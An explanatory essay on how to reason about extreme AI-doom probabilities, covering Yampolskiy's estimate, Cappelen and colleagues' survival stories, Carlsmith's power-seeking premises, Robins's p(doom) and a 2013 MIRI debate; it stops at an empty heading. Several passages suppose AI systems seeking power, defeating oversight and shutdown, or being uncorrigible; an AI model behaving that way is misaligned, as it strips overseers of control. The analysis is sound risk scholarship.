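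He also admitted an inconsistency in his own views. A lottery device with a well-defined 1 in 1,000,000 chance of destroying the world would alarm him much more than the LHC did. Yet he did not believe he could make a million statements with as much authority as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. If he would be wrong more often than that, he should put the chance of disaster above one in a million, and the collider should alarm him more than the lottery. He didn't know which attitude to change. He compared changing one just for consistency to scribbling on two conflicting maps until they match.

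Some of the difficulty comes from the choice of reference class. An error rate over a million statements is an average, and the claim about the collider may be much less likely to be wrong than the typical statement. Yudkowsky could escape the inconsistency by saying so, but he would need an argument for placing the claim among the safest, and that argument might also contain a mistake.

### When a minute probability is sound

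In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander worked out how much an extreme argument should move a careful reader. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That figure is the confidence inside the argument. The reader's own confidence should be lower, because the model may contain programming or modelling errors. If she thought the race was even beforehand and is 99% sure that the model works, she should give the challenger about 0.01 × 50%, or 0.5%. An argument she trusts at 99% can therefore reduce a probability by a factor of at most 100 (less than 7 bits), however extreme its conclusion.

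Online commenters had used the cosmic-ray argument to put the chance of an LHC disaster at about 1 in 10²⁵. Alexander replied that such figures might be right if the argument was sound, but that the simple version of it overlooked the difference between fast and slow black holes. His most extreme example was a creationist calculation that gave odds of 10 to the power of 4,478,296 in favour of a creator. The arithmetic may be correct for proteins forming purely by chance, but the calculation left out the possibility that life began in some other way.

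His election example also shows what limits the formula. When an argument fails, the reader goes back to what she would have believed without it. That was 50% in a two-candidate race, but the chance that a new machine will destroy the planet is far lower, because people have built a great many machines and none has done so. Anyone who assigns a high probability to disaster if the argument is unsound has to defend that number.

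Allowing for error in a model raises a small probability when a plausible fault in the model would favour that outcome. In other cases it makes little or no difference. If Bob holds one of a billion lottery tickets, the organisers might be cheating, but nobody has any reason to think they are cheating in his favour, so his chance of winning remains one in a billion. With a fair die, the chance of ten sixes in a row is about 1 in 60 million, and so is the chance of any particular jumbled sequence of ten throws. If one die in 10,000 is loaded to always land on six, the chance of ten sixes rises to about 1 in 10,000, while the chance of a given jumbled sequence hardly changes.

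A very small probability can also be sound because people have tested the mechanism behind it. Kent cites an estimated 1 in 100 million chance per year that an asteroid 10 km across will hit the Earth. Newton's laws are reliable for this purpose, and smaller asteroids hit the Earth often enough to check the estimate. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check, in which a model of rare disasters must also correctly predict smaller, more common ones.

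They considered the complaint that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They replied that no known mechanism connects pencils with the end of the world, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause it, and the two fears cancel out. The LHC differed because physicists had described ways it might do harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same complaint about AI and replies that the claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny. Some estimates for AI instead give survival a minute probability.

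### Yampolskiy's nines

Suppose an argument puts humanity's chance of survival at 1 in 100 million. A reader finds it convincing but thinks that it has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong humanity has a 20% chance of surviving. The formula gives

0.95 × 0.00000001 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0100000095, or about 1%.

This result is a million times the argument's own figure, which contributes almost nothing to it. The 5% and the 20% are invented, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to them, but it has less force if the reader tries other values and checks which would reproduce the original number.

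| Chance that the argument is wrong | Survival if it is wrong | Resulting chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 1% |
| 5% | 1% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 20 million | 20% | 1 in 50 million |

Even the last row, which requires near-perfect trust in the argument, gives twice the original figure.

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher and computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 99.999999%, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. That leaves a 1 in 100 million chance of survival. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* still cited his estimate in September 2026, but noted that there is no scientific way to determine such odds.

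Yampolskiy has been less exact in conversation. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, the description of his estimate as "99.99 and many more nines percent" is Fridman's. When Fridman asked for the probability over the next hundred years, Yampolskiy gave reasons and no number. He compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", as impossible as perpetual motion. He said developers would have to write the most complex software ever without bugs on the first attempt, and it would have to stay that way for a century or more while it kept changing itself. Humanity would not get a second chance, he said, unlike a bank customer who can get a new password after being hacked.

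In Info-Tech's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, Yampolskiy explained the nines in his estimate of doom. He keeps meeting people who expect doom for reasons independent of his own, and each time "another nine has to be added logically". He may be partly joking, but Ord and colleagues used the same logic of independent arguments to argue for safety. If eight arguments for doom were independent, each sufficient by itself and each with a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all eight were wrong would be one in 100 million. The difficulty is again independence, because people who worry about AI tend to share assumptions, for instance about how soon superintelligence will arrive or how it will pursue its goals. If there is a 1% chance that a shared assumption is wrong and invalidates all eight arguments, meeting a ninth person who shares it does not justify another nine.

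The estimate also seems to be conditional on humanity building a superintelligence, so it leaves out the chance that we never do. Yampolskiy told Fridman that he saw no good long-term outcome "if we create general superintelligences", and that the only way to win was not to play. His arguments also mostly support expecting a loss of control, which could happen without extinction. He allows that people might live on under a superintelligence "like animals in a zoo", which would be a terrible failure of control, but humanity would survive.

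Yampolskiy's most ambitious claim is that control is impossible in principle. *Don't Build Gods*, a later interview on The Great Simplification, describes safe general superintelligence as "a mathematical impossibility". If he had a proof, the 5% in the formula would have to be much smaller. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) quotes Yudkowsky's two senses of "impossible" and says that he himself means a proof. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100% safe.

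*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves Rice's theorem of 1953, a mathematical result that others use for this kind of claim. Suppose a checker could tell, for every possible program, whether it ever does something forbidden. For any program, we could write a new one that runs the old program and then, if that finishes, does the forbidden thing. Checking the new program would show whether the old one ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can answer that question for all programs, so the checker can't exist.

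The theorem rules out a checker that works on every program, but particular programs can still be proved safe. Yampolskiy himself says that people can fully verify a simple noughts-and-crosses program. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, and argues that developers should therefore build AI systems from operations already proved to be aligned. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could be built that way, but even a system that nobody can verify may behave well.

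Even a complete proof that 100% safety is unattainable would fall far short of showing that doom is 99.999999% likely, because a system with a 1% chance of causing catastrophe is also "not 100% safe". Yampolskiy relies on risk accumulating over time, and a steady 17% risk of extinction every year would indeed leave about a 1 in 100 million chance of survival after a century. But no theorem establishes the 17% figure. Fridman objected that making a system do something unintended is very different from making it kill billions of people, and Yampolskiy answered that the damage grows with the system's capability. That is a reasonable engineering argument, but like any such argument it could be wrong. In the 2020 paper, before setting out his case, Yampolskiy wrote that nobody yet knew the status of the control problem "with any degree of confidence".

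Someone persuaded by all this could reasonably put the chance of doom at 95% or 99% if superintelligence is built. Going up to 99.999999% would require a smaller chance of error than any argument of this kind has justified. But Yampolskiy's advice doesn't depend on the higher figure. TechRadar reports that Elon Musk put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10% or 20% and thought the likely benefits outweighed it, and that Yampolskiy called this "a bit too conservative" and wanted development abandoned. Someone who moved from Musk's figure to 99% would have good reason to switch to Yampolskiy's side, and moving further to 99.999999% wouldn't change which side they were on.

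## Multiplying the steps to doom or to survival

Yampolskiy's 1 in 100 million rests on a broad judgement that nobody could control a superintelligence. A forecaster who distrusts such judgements can divide the future into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply the estimates. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but the answer can be near 0 or near 1 depending on which steps the forecaster lists and how they are linked.

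### Four survival stories

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from a two-step argument for doom: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. They list four ways one of these steps could fail. They look a few thousand years ahead, and their "doom" includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and people losing the ability to direct their own lives. It does not include AI taking political control while leaving people a good deal of freedom.

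In the first story, a technical plateau, the science turns out to be too hard. The main objection is that capabilities have been rising steadily with investment, and AI may soon help to improve AI. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level AIs running the economy and the weapons might be enough for disaster. Sceptics reply that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human data. Cappelen and colleagues think such problems could slow progress for decades, but doubt they could do so for millennia.

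A cultural plateau is a lasting worldwide ban, which is hard to achieve because governments don't agree that the danger is real, each developer gains by continuing, and anyone who stops still bears the risk that rivals create. An accident might lead to a ban, much as the *Hindenburg* fire ended the airship industry. But a small accident might not persuade anyone, a very large one is unlikely, and no past accident has held back a technology for a thousand years.

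Despite its name, the alignment story requires only that powerful AIs have no reason to destroy humanity. They could be absorbed in mathematics or leave for space. But companies are building AIs to compete on their behalf, and AIs with almost any goal may compete with people for resources and control. If some harmless AIs did leave, the companies would go back to building ones that stayed and made money.

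The last story is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable dangerous AIs. Every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and would have to keep working for thousands of years while the AIs improved. A 0.1% risk of destruction each year leaves a 5% chance of lasting 3,000 years.

### The arithmetic of four failures

Humanity is doomed, in this model, only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore multiply four chances of failure, each of which assumes that the earlier stories have already failed. They work through several imaginary readers, who assign these chances of success:

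| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **p(doom)** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's p(doom) is 0.9⁴, or 65.6%, and the strong optimist's is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. The optimist's chance of doom is therefore 6,561 times lower, but her chance of survival is only about three times higher (99.99% against 34.4%). The paper mistakenly describes her chance of survival as 6,561 times the pessimist's.

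Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's column and conclude that p(doom) is significant, "say at least 5%", but they don't adopt any of these columns as their own estimate. To show how hard it is to go lower, they suppose that the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity. Keeping p(doom) under 5% then requires more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works.

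Their 5% is less secure than they suggest. Someone who gives each story a 53% chance is hardly an extreme optimist, but gets a p(doom) of 4.9%. The result also depends on the number of stories. Cappelen and colleagues mention that a reader could add a fifth category for "other survival stories", but they don't calculate the effect. If she gives that category a 50% chance too, the moderate optimist's p(doom) halves to 3.1%.

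Extreme pessimism requires far more confidence. For survival to have a 1 in 100 million chance in total, the four stories must average about 1 in 400 million. Survival is at least as likely as the most likely story, so a person who gives a lasting ban a 1 in 1,000 chance must give survival at least that. Yampolskiy's figure seems to assume that somebody builds superintelligence, so he can leave out both plateaus, but alignment and oversight would still have to average 1 in 200 million.

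### From 2.76% to 17.42%

Liron Shapira, host of the programme *Doom Debates*, argues that anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of the 11 claims in his "Doom Train", such as "AGI isn't coming soon". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms people at all significant mental tasks. His argument has the same logical form as the survival stories, since doom requires every way out to fail, but it has more steps.

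Liam Robins, who debated Shapira, has published two estimates based on the list. In June 2025, Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, gave a 15% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2040, a 30% chance that intelligence brings moral goodness, and a 20% chance that people would stop a misaligned AGI in time. His flowchart combined these and other figures into a p(doom) of 30.63%. This seemed too high to him, so he multiplied it by 0.75 because earlier prophecies of doom had failed, by 0.2 because forecasters with good records expected no catastrophe, and by 0.6 because developers and officials seemed unworried:

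0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.0276, or 2.76%.

Robins called the three multipliers Bayes factors, but Bayes' rule applies such factors to odds. Applied correctly, they give 3.8%. He later changed the post's estimate to 3.38% after raising the flowchart's result to about 37.5%. Shapira says in *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* that Robins moved from 3% to 8% during their conversation.

Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, reports a flowchart result of 42.22%. He had become surer that AGI was near and less hopeful that intelligence brings goodness. He was more hopeful about catching a rogue AI, because recent accidents had been serious enough to attract attention without being catastrophic. He also dropped the discounts for failed prophecies and unworried insiders, and replaced the discount for forecasters with a weighted average. He gave 60% of the weight to their median of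 0.88% and 40% to his own figure:

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%.

Little of the rise came from the steps themselves, and Robins says that most of it came from replacing the multipliers with an average. His new flowchart result would have given 3.8% under the old multipliers, whereas the old 37.5% would have given 15.5% under the new average. He admits that the 60% is largely arbitrary. The original headline figure was given to two decimal places, a level of precision that took no account of either choice.

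### When the steps are linked

Suppose a reader thinks Cappelen and colleagues' strong optimist and their pessimist are equally likely to be right. Her p(doom) should be the average of the optimist's 0.01% and the pessimist's 65.61%, which is 32.8%. She would get only 6.25% if she multiplied the four stories' separate chances of failing, which are 50% each.

Multiplying the 50% figures ignores what she would learn from each failure. If the technical plateau failed, she would have reason to think that the pessimist was right. She should then put the chance that a ban also fails at 82%, the chance that alignment fails after that at 89%, and the chance that oversight fails after all three at 90%. Cappelen and colleagues' method requires these conditional figures, and multiplying them by the initial 50% gives 32.8%. The method is sound, but a reader can easily fill in the table with numbers that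 don't assume the earlier failures.

Some of these links appear in the stories. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that conflict between AIs and people makes both alignment and oversight harder. Other links make a joint failure less likely. In one of their examples, a safety technology prevents an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Nobody sees a reason for a ban, and by 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If weaker oversight had let the earlier accident happen, the accident might have led to a ban. When the failure of one defence makes another more likely to work, treating them as independent overstates the probability of doom.

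Safeguards can share weaknesses, just as the arguments behind Yampolskiy's nines can share assumptions. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. Dung and Mai also check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden leaps in capability or companies' unwillingness to pay for safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many weaknesses but also differ a good deal. On this reasoning, adding a mediocre technique that fails for unusual reasons can reduce the overall risk more than adding a better one that fails when the others do.

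Accounting for links between steps can also correct an overly pessimistic forecast. If survival required four things to go right, each with a 50% chance on its own and with the same links between them, the chance of survival would also be 32.8%, rather than 6.25%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance of passing each, and 0.5⁶ is 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction market prices implied about 74%.

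In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used this case to warn against reaching a small number by multiplying the probabilities of a list of stages. He thought people fail to make each probability conditional on the earlier stages having happened. In his view, even those who know the rule struggle to imagine how much they would revise their views if Trump really had won the early states, and people also overlook other routes to the same outcome. The wiki article *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to pass Silver's last stage in the form Silver described.

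Yudkowsky's other complaint was that people prefer moderate probabilities. If nobody assigns any step more than 80%, the combined probability is at most 11% for ten steps and 1.2% for twenty, whatever the subject. Someone who wants to dismiss either a danger or the chance of survival can therefore keep adding steps. For example, if survival has 27 requirements and each is given an even chance, its probability falls below 1 in 100 million.

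Readers of Yudkowsky's post objected that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and that calling it a fallacy lets critics dismiss a calculation without finding a mistake in it. One reader quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that its top forecasters used the method "all the time". Several readers saw no obvious error in a calculation about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) that Yudkowsky had given as an especially bad example. Another partly defended him, arguing that hardly anyone could make each of about 30 steps properly conditional on all those before it.

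Silver's forecast is weak evidence for a general rule, because two-per-cent events do happen and Yudkowsky allowed that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable. The gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence, although some of it may reflect news unrelated to passing the stages. Yudkowsky's examples support checking each step, but they don't show that forecasters should give up multiplying probabilities.

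### Carlsmith's six premises and the many routes to ruin

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used the method with its dangers in view. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether all of the following would be true by 2070, each given the ones before:

1. People can afford to build AIs that plan, understand the world and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.
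2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive.
4. Some deployed AIs do seek power, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

*AI Probability Trees* lists his credences in the first four as 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, which multiply to 13.5%. His total was about 5%, so he must have given the last two a combined chance of a little under 40%. Raising each of the first four by a tenth of its value would have raised the total to about 7%. He called his estimate "highly-unstable", which is similar to the reason Yudkowsky gave for offering none, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

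Carlsmith's 5% covered only catastrophes in which all six premises hold. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, therefore described it in the Alignment Newsletter as a lower bound, and said Carlsmith would add a couple of percentage points for scenarios in which a premise fails. (Shah's own numbers gave 3%, which he then revised to 4%.) A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* also questioned Carlsmith's treating the 5% as roughly the whole risk from power-seeking AI.

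Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), made a broader objection. He thought it might be more natural to see the risk as disjunctive, meaning any one of several failures would be enough for ruin. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a similar complaint. Carlsmith asks, step by step, how humanity might run into a catastrophe, while the reviewer would rather ask how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. He feared that Carlsmith's framing biases people towards low estimates.

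Suppose survival requires that researchers solve alignment, that every leading developer uses the solution, that nobody misuses the resulting AIs, and that governments keep the arrangement going. If each step has a 50% chance, the probability of survival is 6.25% and the probability of doom is 93.75%. The moderate optimist also multiplied four 50% chances, but hers were for the steps to doom, so she got 6.25% for doom and 93.75% for survival.

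The appropriate calculation depends on what a single success or failure would do. A lasting worldwide ban would be enough to save humanity, so it belongs on a list of alternatives. One company's success with alignment might not be enough if another company released a dangerous AI. Cappelen and colleagues' "alignment story" is therefore partly a long list of requirements, because every sufficiently powerful AI has to be harmless or kept in check by the others.

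A forecast can include both kinds of step. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the formula

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that somebody builds transformative AI, p₂ that it takes over, p₃ that it is badly aligned, and p₄ that a well-aligned AI is still not corrigible, meaning that people cannot correct it. If all four are 50%, doom is 12.5% + 6.25%, or 18.75%. Multiplying all four together would give 6.25%, a third of that.

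Adding routes can also mislead, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. If someone lists 20 independent routes to ruin and gives each a 10% chance, the total chance of ruin is 88%. Cautious estimates for each route combine into a confident forecast, as they do with a list of stages, and any overlap between the routes makes the total too high.

Engineers use fault trees and event trees to keep track of both. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it, and an event tree works forwards from an initial fault, such as a reactor losing its coolant. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, explains that these are hard to apply to catastrophic AI risks because people dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the key numbers. Nobody can inspect the connections between a future ban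 and a future AI the way an engineer can inspect a reactor's pipes.

### When a long product justifies an extreme number

Multiplying many probabilities sometimes gives an extreme answer that is correct, such as the roughly 1 in a billion chance that a fair coin lands heads 30 times in a row.

People arguing online about humanity's very long-run survival have asked whether the same reasoning applies to history. Lasting a billion years means getting through a million millennia. If a cautious forecaster never puts the chance of surviving a given millennium above 99.99%, she must put the chance of surviving all of them at no more than about 1 in 10⁴³. To avoid such an extreme forecast, she must be almost certain that humanity would survive some of the millennia.

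The reply is that survival is evidence about the dangers. A civilisation that had lasted 500 million years would almost certainly be good at surviving, so it should expect to get through the next thousand years. One rule of thumb gives civilisation, now about 10,000 years old, an even chance of doubling its age, and the same chance for each doubling after that. Its chance of reaching a billion years is then about 1 in 100,000, which is small but vastly greater than 1 in 10⁴³.

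The same reply applies to Cappelen and colleagues' doubts about oversight. If the annual risk stayed at 0.1%, they would be right that it builds up over thousands of years. But a society that had controlled powerful AIs for 500 years would have evidence that its methods worked, and should become more confident of another safe year. They answer that AI may keep improving, so that old safeguards fail and each new capability brings another dangerous period. If they are right, a good record is weak evidence about AIs that haven't been built yet, and the risks may keep accumulating.

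## The 2013 dispute over forecasting rare successes

A forecaster who distrusts multiplying many probabilities together can instead ask how often people achieve things that looked equally unlikely. In 2013, several people close to Yudkowsky argued with him about whether that question has a usable answer. They were discussing the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded.

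MIRI switched from strategy research to technical research at the start of 2013, according to a participant in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). The participant thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning", very different from anything a builder would design with safety in mind. MIRI was running workshops on mathematical problems, such as how a program that rewrites itself can trust its successors.

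*How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (Hurford 2013), a thread on the forum LessWrong, asked what supported MIRI's reputed "medium" chance and what would count as success. Yudkowsky answered that success meant building a Friendly AI, though he would not think his life wasted if other people used MIRI's work to build one. His main reason for hope was that hardly anyone else was trying. He said that everyone would expect paid researchers to make progress on an ordinary mathematical problem, and that a problem's importance doesn't make it harder. The commenter Furcas also expected progress, but not success. He argued that MIRI was racing people who had the easier task of building any AI at all, and that getting 80% of the way before they finished would save nobody.

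### Apple, Google and a Harry Potter story

Yudkowsky declined to give a figure, as he had in 2008. He said he knew of no even-handed rule that would deny humanity a chance of survival without also ruling out the success of Apple and Google. By the same rule, he said, he would have concluded that he couldn't do the three to five smaller "impossible" things he had already done. He mentioned the AI-box game and his novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. By his account, it had become the most popular Harry Potter fan fiction in the world, and he had used it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

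However, a low forecast does not rule out success. Someone who gives each of 1,000 start-ups a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a giant should expect about one giant, so she has no reason to revise her method when one appears.

Yudkowsky's better complaint was that the outside view throws "a uniform fog" over every ambitious project. Like the forecaster who says "30%" every morning, anyone who uses it to give the future Apple and a thousand doomed competitors the same number can't distinguish the "impossible" things that someone will do from those that nobody can.

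He called his approach "heroic epistemology". Its working rules were to attack the hardest part of the problem and not to rely on somebody else performing a miracle. When a commenter asked for a definition, he said that "antiantiheroic epistemology" might be a better name. He thought that people learn by staying engaged with a problem and waste effort when they ask whether they belong to the class of people who succeed.

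The computer engineer Wei Dai worried that Yudkowsky was justifying his plans with a theory of knowledge he had invented and few others had examined. Dai said that most new ideas are wrong and that Yudkowsky should be more suspicious of his own. But much of heroic epistemology needs no new theory. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that people often try unproven things to learn whether they are possible, and should expect to drop them if they don't work. Someone can try such a thing while believing it has a 2% chance of success.

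### What could people see in advance?

Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, thought that good forecasters could estimate the chances of rare successes. He said that Yudkowsky had picked Apple and Google after they succeeded, and needed to reconcile his story with the experience of venture capitalists, who judge founders before anyone knows the result. Statistics on start-ups already take account of founders' experience and earlier successes. A forecaster could also use the opinions of top investors and, for particular people, those of their colleagues.

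Shulman guessed that such a model would have given the young Apple a medium chance of doing well and "maybe 1-in-100 to 1-in-1000 odds of enormous success". Apple's greatest success came much later, after Steve Jobs left and returned. Google's founders committed fully only once they had an algorithm with obvious commercial value. In both cases, the chance of a smaller success was enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

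Shulman's odds for Apple came decades after the event, so hindsight could have affected them too. He had better evidence from people he had known before they were famous. Mark Zuckerberg, a fellow student, had struck him before Facebook as the most promising entrepreneur he knew. Shulman put Zuckerberg's expected wealth at that time in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A 1% chance of $10 billion is worth $100 million on average, so an expected value of that size doesn't mean a fortune was likely.

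His example from politics shows that such indicators can greatly raise the odds of success and still leave it unlikely. An Eton schoolboy who takes a first-class degree at Oxford, leads its debating society and becomes a party adviser has covered most of the distance "in log odds" to becoming prime minister. Suppose that one Briton in 4 million becomes prime minister, and one in 100 people with this man's record does. The record has moved him about 15 of the 22 bits from his starting odds to even odds, but he still has a 99% chance of never getting the job.

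Yudkowsky proposed a test that would avoid picking winners in hindsight. If the outside view were right, he said, nobody should see an "impossible" success by a person they already knew. Dai replied that Shulman's friends were unusually talented, so he should expect to see a few. At Shulman's odds for Apple, a person who knows 100 founders of that quality has a 10% to 63% chance of seeing at least one succeed enormously.

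Yudkowsky also gave an example in which he had been the sceptic. He had thought Quixey, a start-up building a search engine for apps, was doomed because its idea wasn't good enough. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, had said it would succeed because its founder, Tomer Kagan, would succeed at anything he tried. By 2013 Quixey had got further than Yudkowsky had thought possible, so he raised his opinion of Vassar's judgement. Shulman had heard Vassar say similar things about a number of people and projects, most of which had not become like Quixey. Yudkowsky could remember only one other such prediction. They disagreed about how many such forecasts Vassar had made, and the Quixey forecast is little evidence of his skill unless that number is known.

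### Two successes, and the failures beside them

Shulman wanted Yudkowsky's own failures counted as well. He listed a programming language called Flare, a commercial software project, the open-source plan for AI, and an attempt to build AI, without working on making it Friendly, before the nanotechnology wars that Yudkowsky had expected by 2015. Yudkowsky had also tried several ways of teaching rationality, including a non-fiction book, written exercises, and the Harry Potter story. Shulman said that only the story worked and that most of the others used up time and money without results.

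A small model shows how much the failures matter. Imagine that people come in two kinds. One per cent are gifted and succeed half the time at tasks that most people would call impossible. The other 99% succeed 2% of the time. A stranger attempts two such tasks and succeeds at both. By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is gifted is

(0.01 × 0.5²) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.02²) = 0.0025 ÷ 0.002896, or about 86%.

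If she has also failed at two tasks, each failure multiplies the gifted term by 0.5 and the other term by 0.98, so the answer falls to 62%.

| Her full record | Chance that she is gifted | Chance that she succeeds at the next similar task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1% | 2.5% |
| 1 success | 20% | 12% |
| 2 successes | 86% | 43% |
| 2 successes, 2 failures | 62% | 32% |
| 2 successes, 6 failures | 10% | 7% |

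In this model, each success multiplies her odds of being gifted by 25, while each failure only roughly halves them, so it takes about ten failures to cancel two successes. Even a mixed record can therefore leave her far more promising than a stranger, and to that extent the model supports Yudkowsky.

It also shows the effect of selection after the fact. Suppose that everyone makes ten attempts and the public hears only about the successes. Somebody known for two "impossible" successes has also failed eight times. A gifted person gets exactly two successes in ten attempts 4.4% of the time and an ordinary person 1.5% of the time, but there are 99 times as many ordinary people. Counting the eight unreported failures therefore lowers the chance that she is gifted from 86% to about 3%.

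For Yudkowsky, it is hard to decide what to enter in the table. Flare may not have been an "impossible" task, in which case its failure shouldn't count as a failure at one. The Harry Potter story may not have been an "impossible" task either. Shulman thought the whole mix of results was ordinary for someone who, like Yudkowsky, had stood out in talent searches for gifted children, especially on verbal ability. On that view, the successes were good but not astonishing, and the 2% is too low.

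Yudkowsky suspected that Shulman would have called those same successes unlikely beforehand, so he asked Shulman to name the easiest thing MIRI could do next that would make him doubt his method. Shulman answered that he would stop complaining if MIRI's small team produced two advances as big as the causal networks of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. He also offered to predict how a jury of AI researchers would rate the workshops' output.

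Yudkowsky objected that he shouldn't need two advances, because if Shulman's view made even one very unlikely, then one should already weaken it. The table supports this, since a sceptic who would be 86% convinced by two successes must be 20% convinced by the first. Yudkowsky also rejected academics as the jury, so he and Shulman had no agreed test. He thought academics were poor judges of anything short of overwhelming evidence, and he didn't expect MIRI to win them over "before the end of the world".

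### Why the record doesn't carry over to a harder task

Dai granted that an "impossible" success should raise people's expectations, but only for tasks of about the same difficulty that use similar skills. For a much harder task, or one in another field, the chance of success would be higher than before but still low.

The two-kinds model makes his point precise. The stranger's two successes are evidence about which kind of person she is, but they reveal nothing about how often gifted people succeed at something harder. That number has to come from elsewhere. Suppose it is 1 in 1,000 for gifted people and 1 in a million for the rest. Before she has done anything, her chance at the harder task is about 1 in 91,000. After two successes it is

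0.863 × 0.001 + 0.137 × 0.000001 = 0.00086, or about 1 in 1,160.

The successes have multiplied her chance by almost 80, but it is still below a tenth of one per cent. A hundred more successes at the easier tasks would make it practically certain that she is gifted, but could not raise her chance above 1 in 1,000, the figure assumed for gifted people. Someone who thinks that figure should be 1 in 5 will get a very different answer, and her record can't show which figure is right.

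Shulman gave the example of a young researcher. He could believe that she was a good prospect for a Nobel Prize or, in mathematics, a Fields Medal, but he would need much stronger evidence to believe that she would do work of that standard ten times, since nobody has. As he understood the plan, MIRI had to make many basic discoveries and combine them into a working AI before the rest of the world built an unsafe one. Even a researcher as productive as Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann would not make that likely.

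Yudkowsky didn't believe that Friendly AI was an enormous project, and he thought Shulman was overestimating the work. He expected other developers to fail because they cared too little to avoid several fatal mistakes. So the dispute was partly about the size of the task, which neither Apple's history nor the Harry Potter story could measure.

Shulman had another argument, which didn't depend on anyone's talent. Furcas thought that doom was nearly certain, but that if humanity did survive, there was perhaps a 50% chance that MIRI would have made the difference. Shulman thought these beliefs were hard to reconcile, because the problem would have to be easy enough for a tiny institute to solve but too hard for everyone else. If 10 to 50 people could solve it within 50 years, then a large part of the AI profession could solve it much faster once the danger became obvious. So could a few hundred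 AIs of roughly human ability running 1,200 times faster than people.

Dai doubted the part about AIs because he thought the core of the problem was philosophical, and early AIs might be good at technical work but bad at philosophy. But he was no more hopeful about MIRI. His reference class for Yudkowsky was philosophers who believe they have the right answer to a philosophical problem, nearly all of whom turn out to be wrong or at least incomplete. That class is as open to challenge as the one containing Apple and Google. Choosing between them requires a view on whether Friendly AI is more like philosophy or more like starting a company.

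### Do donors need the number?

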